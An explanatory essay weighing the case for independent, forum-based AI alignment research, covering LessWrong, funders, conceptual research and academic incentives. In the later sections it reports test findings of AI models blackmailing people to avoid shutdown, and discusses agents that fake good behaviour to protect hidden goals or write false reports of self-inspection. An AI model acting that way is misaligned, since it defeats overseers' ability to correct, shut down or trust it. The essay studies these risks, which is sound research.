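# The Case for Independent, Forum-Based AI Alignment Research: John Wentworth and Adam Shimi

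## How independent research on the forums works, and what its defenders claim

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, above all very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the field's goal similarly, as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Most alignment researchers are employed, usually by an AI company, a university or a non-profit. A smaller number work independently. They live on grants, choose their own problems, and publish more on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, than in journals.

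John Wentworth and Adam Shimi have given the fullest defence of independent, forum-based research. Wentworth studies alignment and the theory of agency (what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them), and wrote a practical guide to doing so alone, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). Shimi has written mostly about how alignment researchers gain knowledge and what kinds of work the field needs more of. He later ran Refine, an incubator for people with new approaches.

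### The two forums

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and post. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, covers only alignment, and only members can post there directly. The two sites share a database. Whatever a member posts on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, according to the forum team's *Welcome and FAQ*. Non-members can submit work too, and the forum promises them a decision within three days in its notice *AF Non Member Submission Success*. In the meantime, the public can read the piece and comment on it on LessWrong. In the forum's first three years, several hundred researchers wrote about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to the team's count in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research*.

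The founders of the Alignment Forum deliberately closed its membership. In the discussion around *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one of them recalls that nearly all the researchers they consulted refused to take part in an open forum because the quality of open forums is so low. The admission process is less clear. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved applications listed the usual routes: writing LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, being known to the approver from alignment work, or attending the right event. Critics complained that none of this happens in public and that it probably excludes deserving people.

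Readers judge a post in three main ways. They vote it up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which authors also accumulate (the Alignment Forum keeps a separate count). They comment, so objections appear publicly below the argument. And once a year, LessWrong users write short reviews of posts from an earlier year and vote on which have held up. Wentworth's guide was part of the review of 2021's posts, whose results came out in February 2023. One reviewer had sent it to several people over the year. Another thought its advice was about right, but would have liked a review from someone who had got started by following it.

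Academic papers are judged before they are published. A researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, typically submits a paper to a conference, whose organisers assign it to a few expert reviewers and then accept or reject it. Universities consider accepted papers when they hire and when they decide on tenure, a permanent post. Researchers can post a draft on LessWrong with very few barriers, but nobody is obliged to read it. Wentworth warns newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining a disagreement takes so much work, and advises writing to them directly to ask for feedback. Karma doesn't count towards tenure, but it can help a researcher get a grant because funders read the forums.

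### Conceptual and applied research

The defence of independent work is mostly a defence of what Shimi named conceptual alignment research. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Shimi, August 2021) divides the field in two. Conceptual alignment research clarifies the problem and looks for approaches to it, mostly through argument and mathematics. It includes work on what it would mean for an AI system to deceive people, or why such a system might seek power. Applied alignment research tests these ideas by experiment, or adapts existing fields such as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to alignment questions.

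Shimi insists that the field needs both conceptual and applied research. With conceptual work alone, researchers would have a good abstract understanding of what to do but no way to put it into practice in time. If they did only applied work, they could build and examine models that lend themselves to alignment, but would have no principled idea of what to watch for or which direction to take. Shimi admits that, out of frustration, he called conceptual research "real alignment research" in several conversations, and realised hours later that he didn't believe it.

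The line between applied and conceptual research is blurry in places. In the comments under the essay, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Shimi says was once nearly the whole field, asked where to put software experiments on foundations for AI quite unlike today's machine learning, which wouldn't fit at any machine learning conference. Shimi answered that the distinction applies to pieces of research, not to people, so the experiments count as applied and the thinking behind them as conceptual. Bensinger would have preferred a grid with two axes, from current AI to novel AI and from whiteboards to code. Shimi kept the simpler division because the two kinds of work have different methods, standards of evidence and recruiting needs.

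Concern about recruitment prompted the essay. By 2021 applied research had far more people, publications and prestige than conceptual research. Shimi wrote that the few new conceptual researchers were people who had "bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum" to know what was going on.

### The working life in 2021

Wentworth's guide invites people to do alignment research that is independent in two senses. The narrow sense is self-employment, and the broad sense is working without a template, so that the researcher decides which problems matter, how to frame them and what tools to use. Someone who works under a mentor, or on contract for an alignment organisation, may be self-employed without being independent in the broad sense.

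Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took about a day to write, and the answer came in about a month. The funder was usually the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for work on the long-run prospects of humanity. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, reported in *July 2021* that the LTFF had just switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications. EA Funds' *December 2021* lists $50,000 for Wentworth's research among the public grants the LTFF's managers found most exciting. A grant of that size covers a little over half a year at the income Wentworth describes, so researchers funded this way have to apply repeatedly, even if each application is short.

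Wentworth passes on a rough model, from a fund manager called Oli, of how an applicant for alignment research convinced the LTFF. Usually it took one of these:

- an application that by itself shows a grasp of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which is rare;
- a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust;
- a visible body of writing, typically LessWrong posts and comments, that shows the same grasp and the same seriousness.

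Newcomers should expect to rely on their published writing to get a grant. The application takes only a day because the real case for the grant is already online, in posts that explain the researcher's strategy, the intuitions behind it and plenty of examples. Wentworth recommends preparing with two questions adapted from those the mathematician Richard Hamming asked colleagues at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth guesses that most people who can answer clearly do get paid. The funders cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about which side an applicant took in disputes within the field.

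Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, spent a year trying different things, and received a first grant in late 2019. Somebody with the same background and a firm aim might need only a few months. The guide assumes technical knowledge at about graduate level but no doctorate. Another researcher, commenting on it, described a slower route that began with about a year of blogging in spare time alongside a full-time job. The LTFF then rejected the researcher, and a different funder made an offer a few months later. Self-employment also has drawbacks that vary by country. Shimi, in France, worked through a non-profit that handled the taxes, because self-employed people there have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan.

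### Who pays in 2026

The fund at the centre of Wentworth's advice is closing, as its managers announced in the summer of 2026 in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. One reason for the closure is that many others now make grants in AI safety, whereas few did in 2017. In the announcement, a fund manager also describes legal friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. The manager writes that some of the most exciting grants were legally complex, and the first example given is grants to individuals instead of organisations. Independent researchers live on these grants. EA Funds says they remain within the scope of its new fund and that it is working to make them easier.

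That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and takes applications all year, including from individuals. "What's scarce is organizations," EA Funds wrote in the launch announcement, arguing that there are plenty of programmes for finding and training people but far fewer for helping them found something. A theorist who wants to spend a year working alone on a hard problem can apply, but the announcement is aimed at founders.

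The larger newcomer is Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank applications and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how much money to commit to each. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, expected the first round to bring in $15–25 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The platform has since decided that round's grants, according to *The commons without the tragedy*. Individuals can apply, and if their work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, meaning that an existing charity receives the money on their behalf. *Apply for funding* says that the form takes a few minutes, but also that the platform probably cannot pay anybody in Russia or India.

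Habryka was a manager of the LTFF. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, where independent researchers make their names, and now also runs one of the main platforms where they can ask for funding. Habryka is one of that platform's evaluators. This makes a researcher's forum record easy for funders to find and read, but it also keeps publication and funding within a small group. The LTFF announced that it is routing part of its last money through the platform, and one commenter on the announcement observed that in so small a field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

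The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs early work on new technologies, is another option. Its *Secure AI Grant* is open to individuals and awards a total of $4.5–5.5 million a year. A separate scheme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers money, office space and computing power, but prioritizes projects whose members will work in person at Foresight's hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

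| Funder | Size of grant | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF in 2021, as Wentworth describes it | No set size; $50,000 to Wentworth that December | About a month |
| Transformative AI Fund, from EA Funds | Typically below $150,000 | No figure promised yet |
| Lightcone Commons | No set size | About two months from the deadline, with rounds every three months |
| Secure AI Grant, from the Foresight Institute | Typically $10,000 to over $300,000 | Within eight weeks of the deadline |

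An independent researcher in 2026 therefore has more funders to apply to than Wentworth had, but usually waits longer for a decision from each. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027, and lets some donors' delegates make small grants immediately. Governments now fund alignment research too. The British institute's Alignment Project has raised £27 million, an amount of the same order as the LTFF's total grants over nine years, and has chosen 60 projects for its first cohort.

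### The case in three premises

The argument below combines points from Wentworth and Shimi, who stress different parts of the defence and don't set it out as a numbered argument. Wentworth focuses on the state of the field, which he thinks lacks even the right way to frame its questions, and on the freedom of people who have no commitment to an existing agenda. Shimi focuses on what conferences publish and universities reward. Neither wants everyone to work alone. Wentworth addresses people who would enjoy choosing their own research direction, and Shimi wants applied research to flourish as well.

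1. Alignment does not yet have the right concepts, so it needs people who bring new ones and have no tie to an existing agenda.
2. Academic incentives, and others like them, steer researchers away from that work and towards problems on which progress is easier to make and to show.
3. Independent researchers who publish on the forums can do that work better, because they choose their own problems and can argue for an idea before it is ready for a formal paper.

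Conclusion: independent, forum-based alignment research deserves support, in money and in people.

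## Does a field without settled concepts need researchers without a set agenda?

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth argues that alignment researchers lack both answers and the right frames, meaning the concepts needed to pose the questions. They are confused about what agency is, and they are trying to solve a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet, involving technology nobody has built. Finding the right frames is therefore a central part of the job. Wentworth is also fairly sure that the current frames aren't enough, so he wants people who will decide for themselves what the key problems are. Anyone committed to the strategy of a senior researcher or an organisation is badly placed to do that, because the strategy assumes the current frames.

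The last step is the weakest, because someone who has worked within an agenda for years may be the first to see where it fails. Wentworth does have some support from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the core problem. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that people often go for years without questioning assumptions that guide their work, and by then are too settled to change.

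Wentworth calls the field preparadigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is, roughly, the concepts, methods and standards that a mature science shares. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Writers could choose their experiments fairly freely because there was no standard list of phenomena to explain, but they argued with rival schools as much as they studied light.

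Wentworth accepts that alignment researchers also have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frame, their tools and the intuitions behind their strategy, often informally, both to spread their ideas and to get paid. But explanation may not create a paradigm. In Kuhn's account, an approach wins by solving a few problems that the field already regards as pressing. A researcher who took this seriously would find out which problems the rival camps care about and solve one of them with the new frame. Somebody still has to develop that frame, so the premise still holds, but one impressive result would do more to establish it than a long defence of a strategy.

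The field still hasn't agreed on what alignment is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. An AI might count as aligned if it reliably does what its users want, if its use doesn't worsen harmful social trends, or if it doesn't pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make up fewer falsehoods serves the first and often the second, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. This disagreement is partly about which harms matter most, which new concepts alone won't settle. Wentworth's claim is about the concepts missing within the third ideal.

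Researchers who choose their own problems can choose badly, and Wentworth offers two safeguards. The first is the two Hamming questions, about the field's main problems and how to solve them, which are meant to correct what he considers newcomers' most common mistake, having no idea what the main obstacles are. The second is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. Shimi had observed that most people who try to go where nobody has gone end up going in the most obvious direction. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and warns that an idea based on programming and a little machine learning has probably occurred to someone already. Benson-Tilsen describes a similar trap, in which newcomers question whichever assumption is easiest to question ("alignment to what?") and so avoid learning what earlier researchers worked out.

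### Learning about systems that don't exist yet

Shimi's deeper reason for wanting unusual methods is that alignment researchers can't yet test their ideas on the systems they are meant for. In 2021 he compared alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or test a drug against it. He calls ways of producing knowledge "epistemic strategies". For example, scientists make a claim about the world and check it, and engineers try a design, watch it fail and fix it. Alignment researchers can do both with today's AI or with toy versions of the problem, but they then need a separate argument that the results carry over to far more powerful systems. Both strategies remain useful, but they no longer guarantee that a wrong idea will eventually fail a test.

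Shimi therefore looks to fields that have had to learn in other ways, above all theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. One of his examples starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of goals. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents that collect rewards by moving between states. They expressed a goal as rewards attached to states, then generated its variants by swapping which state carries which reward. In environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most of the variants includes seeking power.

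The implications for a real AI are unclear, because nobody knows how its goal will be picked from all the possible ones. Shimi answers with an analogy to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The algorithm is fast in practice, but on the worst inputs its running time grows exponentially. Averaging over typical inputs might explain the difference, but nobody knows which inputs are typical. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng instead averaged the running time over small random changes to each input, and found that even the worst of these averages was low. Almost any small change to a hard input makes it easy.

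For Shimi, goals that give an AI no reason to seek power are also narrow peaks, but designers want to land on one of these, and a small error will make them miss. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it is too weak to support a forecast. The analogy also helps critics, who can ask whether real environments have the required symmetries, or whether swapping rewards between states resembles the way people choose goals. It is also unclear whether such a swap counts as a small error.

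A fellow researcher objected to Shimi's interest in method, telling him that agreeing on high-level principles before doing the concrete work has a very poor record, and that philosophers of science have done little to improve science. Shimi replied that he meant scientists who examine their own methods for practical reasons, which he believes was common in physics and biology until the early twentieth century. The Turner example partly supports him, since his analysis led to specific questions about a theorem. But the theorem came first, and he doesn't show that studying methods would have produced it.

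### Six assumptions that can fail together

In 2022, while working at Conjecture, an alignment company, Shimi wrote *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. It lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers normally make but that may not hold for very capable AI. The reasons they may fail all involve optimisation, by which he means the ability to work things out and change the world accordingly.

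- Boundedness: researchers can estimate the limits of the problem. A bridge designer knows roughly what load to expect, but nobody knows how strongly an AI might optimise, short of the limits set by physics.
- Direct access: they can experiment on the thing itself. In 2022 there were no systems of the kind that worried Shimi.
- Iteration: they can fail safely and try again. The Apollo engineers broke parts constantly and fixed them, but a powerful AI that goes wrong may leave no second chance.
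- Relaxed ergodicity: they can predict what a system will do later by averaging over what it might do now. Strong optimisation brings about outcomes that used to be too improbable to count.
- Closedness: they can study the system apart from its surroundings. An AI might exploit whatever their model leaves out, as some attackers break into computers by measuring how much power a chip uses.
- Newtonian response: a push has a predictable effect. An AI might reach the same end by another route, as a cancer can adapt when a drug blocks only some of its signalling pathways.

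In other fields, one or two of these assumptions fail. Geologists cannot rerun the past, and nobody can practise preventing nuclear war by trial and error. Shimi thinks alignment is unusual in that all six are in doubt at once, and that one failure can cause another. For example, waiting to study powerful AI until it arrives would restore direct access, but this is only safe if researchers can also iterate. They cannot count on iterating if the problem is unbounded, because then there is no limit on how much damage a failed first attempt might do. An AI that exploits its surroundings and gets round interventions also has more ways to make the future unlike the present, which makes the averages in the fourth assumption less reliable.

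Shimi wants readers to debate the assumptions instead of relying on them without noticing. He doesn't ask them to accept that every assumption fails, although he adds that Conjecture expected each to break by default. The items on his list are less independent than they look, because each depends on the expectation that advanced AI will optimise strongly and be hard to interrupt. If that expectation is wrong, most of the six reasons weaken together.

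### Productive mistakes

Shimi concludes that if no method can be trusted by itself, the field should try many. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), he says that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress. He borrows the idea of productive mistakes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two men formulated a conjecture that later became the route to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Copernicus's work was also productive, although he at first predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's followers did.

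A productive mistake is a wrong or incomplete idea that still reveals part of the answer. For example, Shimi doubts Wentworth's main hypothesis, which is roughly that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts, but finds that it changes how people think about giving an AI human values. Any single angle yields less new evidence the longer people work from it, so ten copies of the best researcher would be worth less than ten good researchers who approach the problem differently.

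One commenter on the essay agreed that success probably goes with variety but doubted that researchers should aim for it. Ideally, the commenter argued, variety comes from many people thinking carefully about the problem. If they pursue it for its own sake, they may get "wacky approaches" and give up principled thinking too early. The commenter also noted that plenty of bad ideas looked bad at the start too, and asked how anyone could have told them apart from the good ones at the time. Shimi's historical cases don't help answer this because they are all successes. He does have a minimum standard, since the researchers he praises all understand the usual arguments for why alignment is hard, but this only narrows the field and doesn't identify which ideas to pursue.

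A harder objection to meet is that alignment research has to solve a particular problem, perhaps by a deadline, while a strange idea in the history of science counts as a success if it solves any important problem. Shimi admitted that fundamental science has usually taken longer than the five to fifteen years he thought might be left, and hoped to speed it up by studying what had held scientists back. Another commenter pointed out that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case a varied field should include a few people trying to prove that it has none, and Shimi was open to this.

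There is also a case for concentrating effort. In a later debate, a critic of Shimi argued that most researchers should improve existing methods instead of looking for an unheard-of one, because three or four scientifically sound approaches could together cover nearly all of what matters, and those with momentum are the most likely to be used. This argument holds if the approaches fail for different reasons. If they all depend on people being able to judge what an AI has done, they could all fail when people can't, and adding a fourth would help little.

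### What changes when capable AI exists

Direct access is very different in 2026 because researchers can now test AI agents that carry out long tasks, and the results are encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly during 2025. After fairly simple changes to their training, a group of failures that included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown fell to essentially zero. Leike is judging his own employer's products with a test he calls very imperfect, but he also reports progress at OpenAI and Google.

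AI systems can do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and public benchmarks for measuring them. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the human ideas did not improve the results. For problems as well defined as these, a newcomer with an unusual background has little to add. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks can show whether a fix works, and they set aside problems where flawed human judgement could miss errors.

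Some researchers now think iteration will be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He expects AI to improve smoothly enough for people to fail many times, learn and still be all right. Shimi's argument against waiting depends on his doubt that people can safely fail and try again with powerful AI.

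Leike doesn't go so far, and says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger made the same point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), and described a danger he thought researchers had barely encountered. Companies have reason to train AI on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. The agent would then behave well to protect those goals, and further training on results would no longer correct them.

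Hubinger wants to study this in advance with model organisms, AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what to look for. That restores some trial and error, but model organisms are the kind of stand-in Shimi had in mind, and someone still has to argue that they resemble real misaligned systems. One reply to Hubinger returns to the expectation behind all six assumptions. The commenter thinks today's AI already provides evidence about the difficult parts, because it shows that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

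*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives Wentworth's answer to good news about current models. If trial and error can solve alignment, he argues, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should work on the cases where it can't. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms questions how sure anyone can be about those cases. He imagines a roughly human-level AI, under heavy guard, that mostly accepts correction, and asks whether a very careful team could iterate from there to one that accepts it fully. He puts the chance of avoiding a sudden jump in ability at 75%, of catching deception at 50%, and of not being misled by confused concepts at 30%, which multiply to about 11%. These are rough guesses, but they show that Harms, like Wentworth, expects the attempt to fail and, unlike Wentworth, isn't certain that it will.

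In the comments, Wentworth replied that training rewards an AI for looking as if it accepts correction, and puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. A model could learn to write convincing reports of searching its own mind for bad intentions without doing any such search. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student might fake understanding on one test, but after enough varied tests a teacher can reasonably conclude that the student understands. Wentworth thinks people who measure an easy stand-in for what they care about usually misinterpret the results, and would do better to ignore them. That seems too strong as a general rule, since varied tests do rule out some explanations, but the argument is more persuasive for an AI that knows when it is being watched.

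In *The Plan* (2025), his latest research plan, Wentworth gets around the lack of access in another way, by checking his theory of concepts against ordinary physical systems. In a box of gas, tiny uncertainties about the molecules grow with every collision, so after a short time the only useful facts left are the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. A superintelligence would have to describe the gas in the same terms. If other concepts are natural in this sense, researchers can learn something about how an advanced AI will think before anyone builds it. Progress is slow, and Wentworth writes that he needs a new foothold but doesn't know what it will look like. One commenter complained that he generalises from too few examples.

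He still expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck even when AI does much of the work, because somebody has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is more hopeful that AI will find the missing solution. But in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. The first estimate is a good reason to try several approaches, but the second suggests that those that begin with a search for new concepts may have very little time.

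### Many approaches, in many places

None of this requires a forum. Shimi wrote his essays on the six assumptions and on productive mistakes at a company. Vincent Conitzer has a group for conceptual research on safe AI at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he asks whether agency is even a good way to think about the subject, much as Wentworth might. Jha and colleagues published their analysis of the field's conflicting concepts at a leading machine learning conference. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of their reviews. Its editorial board includes Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work is among Shimi's examples of productive mistakes. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a large non-profit that will pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which could fail.

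Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, agrees that nobody can responsibly test AI to failure when the failure could be catastrophic, but concludes that alignment research needs stricter checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim, though ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. The worry about unchecked claims applies equally to forum posts, and a researcher with an original frame may find it especially hard to get anyone to check the work.

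A lack of settled concepts is a reason to let researchers choose their own problems and methods. They can have that freedom in a university group, and self-employed researchers give it up when they adopt a popular agenda.

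## Do academic incentives steer researchers away from the hard problems?

University researchers can choose their own topics in principle, but they need grants, publications and eventually a permanent job. Wentworth and Shimi argue that the people who control these mostly reward something other than progress on alignment.

### What universities and conferences reward

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth writes that academics applying for grants routinely make up reasons why their research will help the world, and that his undergraduate education explicitly taught this. He adds that nobody hires an economist or a statistician to check whether the promised benefits are likely, so a proposal only has to sound good. By contrast, he expected the LTFF to look unfavorably on applicants who tried to sound prestigious.

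Exaggerating in proposals is a bad habit, but it doesn't by itself draw researchers away from hard problems, because an academic who can make any project sound useful could do the same for a strange one. Wentworth also concedes that academics can probably spend most of their research time on alignment without leaving their jobs more easily than other newcomers can.

Shimi's stronger complaint is that, as far as he knew in 2021, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research. Some of it appeared in workshops, the smaller meetings attached to conferences, but he pointed out that these don't count in the same way towards jobs and tenure.

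He had earlier proposed a journal or conference for alignment, and Ryan Carey had replied that researchers should aim for existing venues. Several conferences had added keywords for safety. They had accepted about ten safety papers the previous year, and the authors would review the next year's submissions. Carey admitted that two well-known pieces of work were still very hard to publish. One was logical inductors, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The other was debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Researchers also felt some pressure to write about more conventional topics, but Carey thought this "an acceptable cost for being in a high-prestige field".

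Shimi answered that both of Carey's exceptions were conceptual research, so only applied work was benefiting from the improvement. This is a convincing description of 2021. The barrier is lower now, as Jha and colleagues' conference paper shows, and the Alignment Journal is close to what Shimi proposed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts speculative theory about advanced AI as part of an academic discipline. None of this shows how hiring committees treat such work.

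### The academic side's case

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) to interest machine-learning researchers in safety. Hendrycks argued that the paper lists so many problems that solving them will take thousands of people, far more than the small community then discussing them. He wanted over a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety.

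Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a fuller case in 2022, in a series of forum posts on Pragmatic AI Safety. They argue that machine-learning researchers have the best record of solving technical problems in AI, from protein folding to superhuman poker, even though their conferences and citation counts work badly in some ways. These researchers break a distant goal into small problems that many people can work on at once, measure progress objectively, and have to convince anonymous reviewers that the work is valuable. Research is much harder to divide among thousands of people when researchers are still looking for its basic concepts.

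The two also answer the charge that academics choose easy problems. They advise researchers to avoid areas too confused for anyone to make progress, which in their view include much of the work on futuristic risks, and areas so orderly that others have already found the easy results. The best problems lie between these extremes. Inventing a way to measure something is a good example, because it is difficult and makes later progress easier for everyone.

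Hendrycks and Woodside disagree with Wentworth more deeply about partial progress. They think that making a system 99.99% safe instead of 99.9% is very valuable, and that people can contain the remaining errors with other safeguards, including other AI systems. They accept that an AI far more intelligent than everything around it could defeat many more of those safeguards, so they want to prevent any single system from getting so far ahead. Wentworth is worried about this kind of AI. If people can't prevent it, improvements to today's systems may be worth much less than they appear.

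Some statements from the academic side support Wentworth and Shimi. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). They also advise doing only one or two non-standard things in a project, because reviewers and readers may not understand one that departs further from the norm. That is sensible career advice, but it would rule out most attempts to rebuild a field's concepts. But when they rewrote the paper's agenda for readers who worry about existential risk, they kept many of the same research areas and added a few. The audience seems to have affected the paper's justifications more than its choice of problems.

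Peer-reviewed safety research is not rare. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of 383 papers published up to November 2023, with the number growing each year. Its author wants the field to put already measurable risks first while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. Shimi could accept all of this, since he never doubted that applied work gets published.

Peer review also misses mistakes. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map, which passed peer review even though it had a flaw that nobody found for years. The paper uses this example to argue for starting safety research early, so that researchers have time to find out which ideas fail.

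### The median researcher problem

Wentworth has a more general reason to distrust large fields. He claims that a field's typical researchers, not its best ones, decide which ideas spread. If most people in a discipline understand statistics poorly, they will go on citing and teaching a popular result that depends on bad statistics, even though the best researchers notice the problem. A small community with a high average standard could therefore do better than a whole discipline. Wentworth thinks LessWrong could be such a community, though he doesn't expect academics to recognise it.

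He says he believes this mostly from watching how people pass research on. One commenter thought the heads of laboratories matter more, because they decide what their staff can get away with. Another remembered a researcher admitting, before psychology's failed replications became a scandal, that most work in the field had shaky foundations, but "this is the way the game is played". That researcher understood the problem but had no incentive to fix it. Laboratory heads may be no freer, since they need publications to keep their staff employed.

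A third commenter argued that the average researcher's judgement matters much more in fields where results are so hard to check that only good researchers can recognise good research. An average engineer, by contrast, can see whether an aeroplane flies, so good engineers gain influence even if most of their colleagues couldn't have designed it.

This last objection fits the evidence better than Wentworth's version, but it also counts against the forums. Conceptual alignment research is among the hardest kinds of research to check, and readers' votes on LessWrong help decide what other people see. If typical researchers control which ideas spread, typical readers have that power on LessWrong. One sceptic also pointed out that academia has a higher barrier to entry than blogging, so it isn't obvious why the forum's standards should be better.

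Hendrycks wants thousands more people in safety research. Wentworth's argument implies that this would help only if the newcomers' judgement were good enough, since they would soon be the majority.

### Why easy problems win

In December 2024 Wentworth applied similar reasoning to alignment itself. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped alignment researchers would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster. He now thinks most of them have settled on what he calls streetlighting, which is working on easy problems instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

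Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two imaginary computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Both enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when cameras and other sensors give people a false picture. Bob works on debate. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy-related technical work. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress, but they find it very hard to measure whether that progress matters.

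An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and in each round funders renew 10% of those working on hard problems and 70% of those working on easy ones. After two rounds, on average 0.5 people remain on hard problems and 24.5 on easy ones, so 98% of those left work on easy problems. The table also shows what happens if far more newcomers choose hard problems, or if funders are more patient with those who do.

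| Newcomers (hard, easy) | Renewed each round (hard, easy) | Left after two rounds (hard, easy) | Survivors doing easy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 10%, 70% | 0.5, 24.5 | 98% |
| 90, 10 | 10%, 70% | 0.9, 4.9 | 84% |
| 50, 50 | 50%, 70% | 12.5, 24.5 | 66% |

This calculation leaves out the value of the work. Easy problems would come out ahead whether they were useless or the right ones to work on, and Wentworth accepts that his model allows for both. A field full of easy work is therefore weak evidence that its researchers have chosen badly. In this example, patient funders also make more difference than ambitious recruits.

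Alice and Bob don't work at a university. Wentworth names MATS and AI Safety Camp, two training programmes for newcomers, as typical ways into the field, along with short grants. Independent researchers depend on the same sort of money. His second premise does cover incentives that resemble academic ones, but if these are just as strong outside universities, leaving a university doesn't protect researchers from them.

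Companies add a different kind of selection. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is so difficult that racing is indefensible. Another has a view that can be stretched to justify it. The executive, perhaps sincerely, adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than the adviser's own view.

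Wentworth thinks selection can't explain everything, because newcomers drift towards easier problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who also works on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that if an AI can tamper with the sensors, people may never find out that something went wrong, so they can't correct it or train against it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors at all, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier.

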